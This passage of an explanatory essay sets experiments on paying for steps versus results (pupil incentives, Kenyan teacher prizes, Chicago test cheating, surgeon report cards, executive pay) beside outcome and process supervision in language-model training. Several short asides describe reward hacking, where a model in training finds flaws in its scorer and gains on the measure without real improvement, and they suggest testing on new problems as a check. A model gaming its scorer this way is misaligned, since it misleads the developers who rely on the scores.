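The evidence for paying for steps in these trials therefore comes from one group of pupils in one city. Comparing Dallas with New York and Chicago also means comparing children of different ages in different school systems. Fryer's working paper, *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2010), firmly concluded that rewarding inputs raises achievement and rewarding outputs does not. The published version calls its discussion of this contrast speculative.

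The working paper also covered Washington, DC, where pupils earned up to $10 a day for attendance, good behaviour and other activities, according to the Institute of Education Sciences (2010), a US government research agency. In *The Power and Pitfalls of Education Incentives*, Fryer and Allan review experiments in five cities and describe the gains from paying for activities such as homework and reading as modest. Hirshleifer cites several studies elsewhere in which paying pupils for results raised test scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

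### Knowing how to raise the result

Interviews in New York suggest why paying pupils for test scores had so little effect there. Researchers observed ten classrooms and followed twelve pupils and their families. The pupils liked the scheme. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they almost unanimously chose to take the paid tests every day.

When the researchers asked pupils how they could earn more on the next test, every pupil found the question hard. They suggested reading the test questions more carefully or checking that they had entered their answers correctly. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. In Dallas, pupils only had to know how to read a book to earn money.

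Fryer also considers noise as an explanation. Luck plays little part in earning a reward for reading a book, a larger part in course grades and the largest in test scores. The schemes' effects followed the same order, with the least noisy reward working best. The New York tests also adapted to each pupil's answers and could quickly move to material the class had not covered, so the results may have felt arbitrary. However, Fryer points out that noise alone doesn't explain why pupils neglected activities that would have raised their scores on average.

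Skill seemed to matter in Karnataka too. Nearly 60 percent of the providers had advanced training in obstetrics or a related field. Among providers with bonuses for results, those with this training had bleeding rates 9 percentage points lower than those without it. They were also 36 percentage points more likely to report trying a new strategy than equally qualified providers without a bonus. Among providers with bonuses for steps, training made no difference to the bleeding rate.

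This fits Prendergast's argument that paying for results uses knowledge the employer lacks. But the researchers could not assign training at random, and better-trained providers may differ in other ways. For example, they worked in better-equipped clinics, although adjusting for equipment did not change the result. In the published version, *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021), the researchers write only that providers with advanced qualifications "may have performed better" under contracts for results.

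A language model that has not learned a good method is like the New York pupils, because the score doesn't specify what to change. But a pupil took ten tests in a year, while a training run may include millions of attempts. If some of those attempts use a rare method and succeed, training can reinforce it.

### Gains on the measure alone

A charity's prize scheme in Kenya raised teachers' scores on the formula that decided their prizes but had little visible effect on learning. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) describe how the charity randomly chose 50 of 100 primary schools and offered their teachers household goods and clothing worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. Prizes depended on each school's average in the district exams.

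To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away from the exam, the formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed it. On multiple-choice papers that score was 15 out of 100, but a pupil who guessed every answer would get about 25. Teachers could therefore raise the average just by getting pupils to sit the exam.

In the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula than the comparison schools. About two-thirds of this gain came from more pupils taking the exam, and the rest came from higher marks. The dropout rate was unchanged, so the extra exam-takers were pupils who were already enrolled.

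Those higher marks may not have reflected better learning. The estimated gain was about zero on a separate exam that the charity gave, which did not affect the prizes and was mostly not multiple choice in the second year. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance, but other results also suggest that pupils may not have learned more. Headmasters reported more sessions of exam practice, while teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework. The gain on the prize formula disappeared in the year after the scheme ended.

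The gain also grew between the first and second years, after teachers had seen how the prizes worked. The teachers' own accounts of what had changed were unreliable. Three-quarters of those interviewed said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but pupils' reports showed no increase.

Paying teachers for scores can also have broader effects. Glewwe and colleagues cite a randomized trial in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman. Pupils also improved in subjects that didn't count toward their teachers' bonuses and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding.

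Some teachers in Chicago raised scores by cheating. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, examined every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the city's standardized tests from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes with two warning signs:

- a large rise in scores that did not last into the next year
- suspicious patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of difficult questions.

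In honest classrooms the two signs are almost unrelated, so finding both is strong evidence of cheating. Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

In 2002, the school district let the researchers test the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous year, first on the original test and then on the retest a few weeks later.

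| Classrooms | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random selection (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The retest distinguished good teaching from cheating. The average gain across the city on the original reading test was 14.3. The most suspicious classes had appeared to gain twice that much, but the retest showed that their real gains were slightly below average. Testing a model on new problems under tighter controls can reveal false gains in the same way.

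Cheating also increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation, and it soon began holding back pupils who failed to reach a minimum standard. In classes one standard deviation below average, probation raised the chance of suspected cheating on a test by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, both large increases from a base rate of 1.1 percent. Classes with high scores, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during these years, so the threat alone was enough to increase cheating.

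Publishing results can distort behaviour even when no bonus depends on them. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states also published figures for individual surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon often knows more about a patient than the records show. A surgeon could therefore get a better rating, without operating any better, by refusing patients who were riskier than their records suggested.

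*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for surgery. When surgeons turn sicker patients away, the death rate among patients who have the operation can fall even if care does not improve. Earlier research credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care, but it counted only patients who had the operation.

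Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed elderly patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The researchers compared trends in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards appeared, surgeons did more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients.

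One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the overall effect was harmful, at least in the short run. Their conclusion assumes that nothing else changed the trends in the two states at the same time.

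A model in training normally can't turn down a hard problem, but developers can create the same illusion of improvement when they decide which attempts to count. For example, the apparent gain of K2-Horizon's search specialist almost disappears if attempts that exceeded the length limit count as failures.

### Credit for luck

Bonuses for results can also reward luck, which probably explains some of their high cost in Karnataka. Providers received about $270 if none of their patients' newborns died. The researchers surveyed about 21 mothers per provider, and the state's newborn death rate was 25 per 1,000 births. A provider with average patients who gave average care would have had a 59 percent chance of earning this bonus without changing anything.

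The bonus for reducing heavy bleeding was uncertain too. If a provider's true rate of heavy bleeding was 30 percent, the rate measured among 21 mothers would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Chance could easily change one provider's measured rate by more than the contract did. The trial could still detect the contract's effect because it averaged over many providers.

Companies could remove some kinds of luck from executives' pay but often don't. In 2001, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied changes in company performance that chief executives don't control, such as those caused by oil prices, exchange rates or industry-wide conditions. Pay responded to this luck about as strongly as it did to performance in general. It responded less at better-governed companies, such as those with a large shareholder on the board.

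In training terms, these companies failed to subtract a baseline. If executives can't affect the oil price or their company's exposure to it, tying their pay to the price makes their income less certain without changing their incentives.

Rewarding executives for luck can make sense. When an industry is booming, rivals may offer them more, so a company may have to raise their pay to keep them.

If companies rewarded executives for good luck but did not punish them for bad luck, executives would gain by making the company's results depend more on luck. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn reported this asymmetry in 2006, but Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen re-examined it in 2020 and found none. The 2020 result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that pay rises with good luck and falls with bad luck.

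Misattributed credit has a closer parallel in football. In 2019, Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page compared shots that were taken from similar positions and hit the goalpost. Whether such a shot goes in or bounces out is close to random, so the players who score have shown no more skill than those who don't. Even so, scoring improved the players' ratings and influenced their managers' later decisions about them.

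The observers could have judged the shot itself, but they gave extra credit for the result. Outcome supervision makes the same error when it credits a good setup based on a lucky or botched finish. These errors would average out over many shots, as they do over many responses at lambda = 1, but a manager has to pick the team after only a few matches.

People mistakenly judge decisions by their outcomes even when they have all the relevant facts. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a heart operation with an 8 percent risk of death. The students knew what the doctor had known. They still rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although they generally agreed that the outcome should not affect their judgment. A 2023 replication of the first experiment, with several hundred participants,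 found the same bias.

This bias could also affect the people who label reasoning steps for training. Hiding the final answer from them would prevent it, but they might then miss errors that the answer would reveal. Yeadon and colleagues found that language models that judge steps are also easily influenced by the outcome.

### When each kind of pay works

Paying for results works best when people know how to improve them and the measure is hard to manipulate. Safelite met both conditions. The New York pupils didn't know how to raise their scores, while teachers in Kenya and Chicago found ways to raise scores without teaching better. A model can make up for missing knowledge with more attempts, but those attempts also give it more chances to find a flaw in the scorer.

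Paying for steps works when someone already knows which steps lead to the result and can check them cheaply. The trials in Karnataka and in the Mumbai and Pune schools are the only two here that tested both paying for steps and paying for outcomes in the same setting. In both trials, paying for steps did at least as well and cost less for the same improvement. But the researchers had proven treatments or well-designed lessons to reward, and developers often have no comparable steps to reward for the problems they most want a model to solve.

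Employers and other evaluators are poor at separating skill from luck, even when they can observe the work itself. Stronger oversight reduced the problem in executive pay, but people still counted outcomes even when they knew they should not. An employer often has only a few results for each worker, so one lucky success can affect a career.
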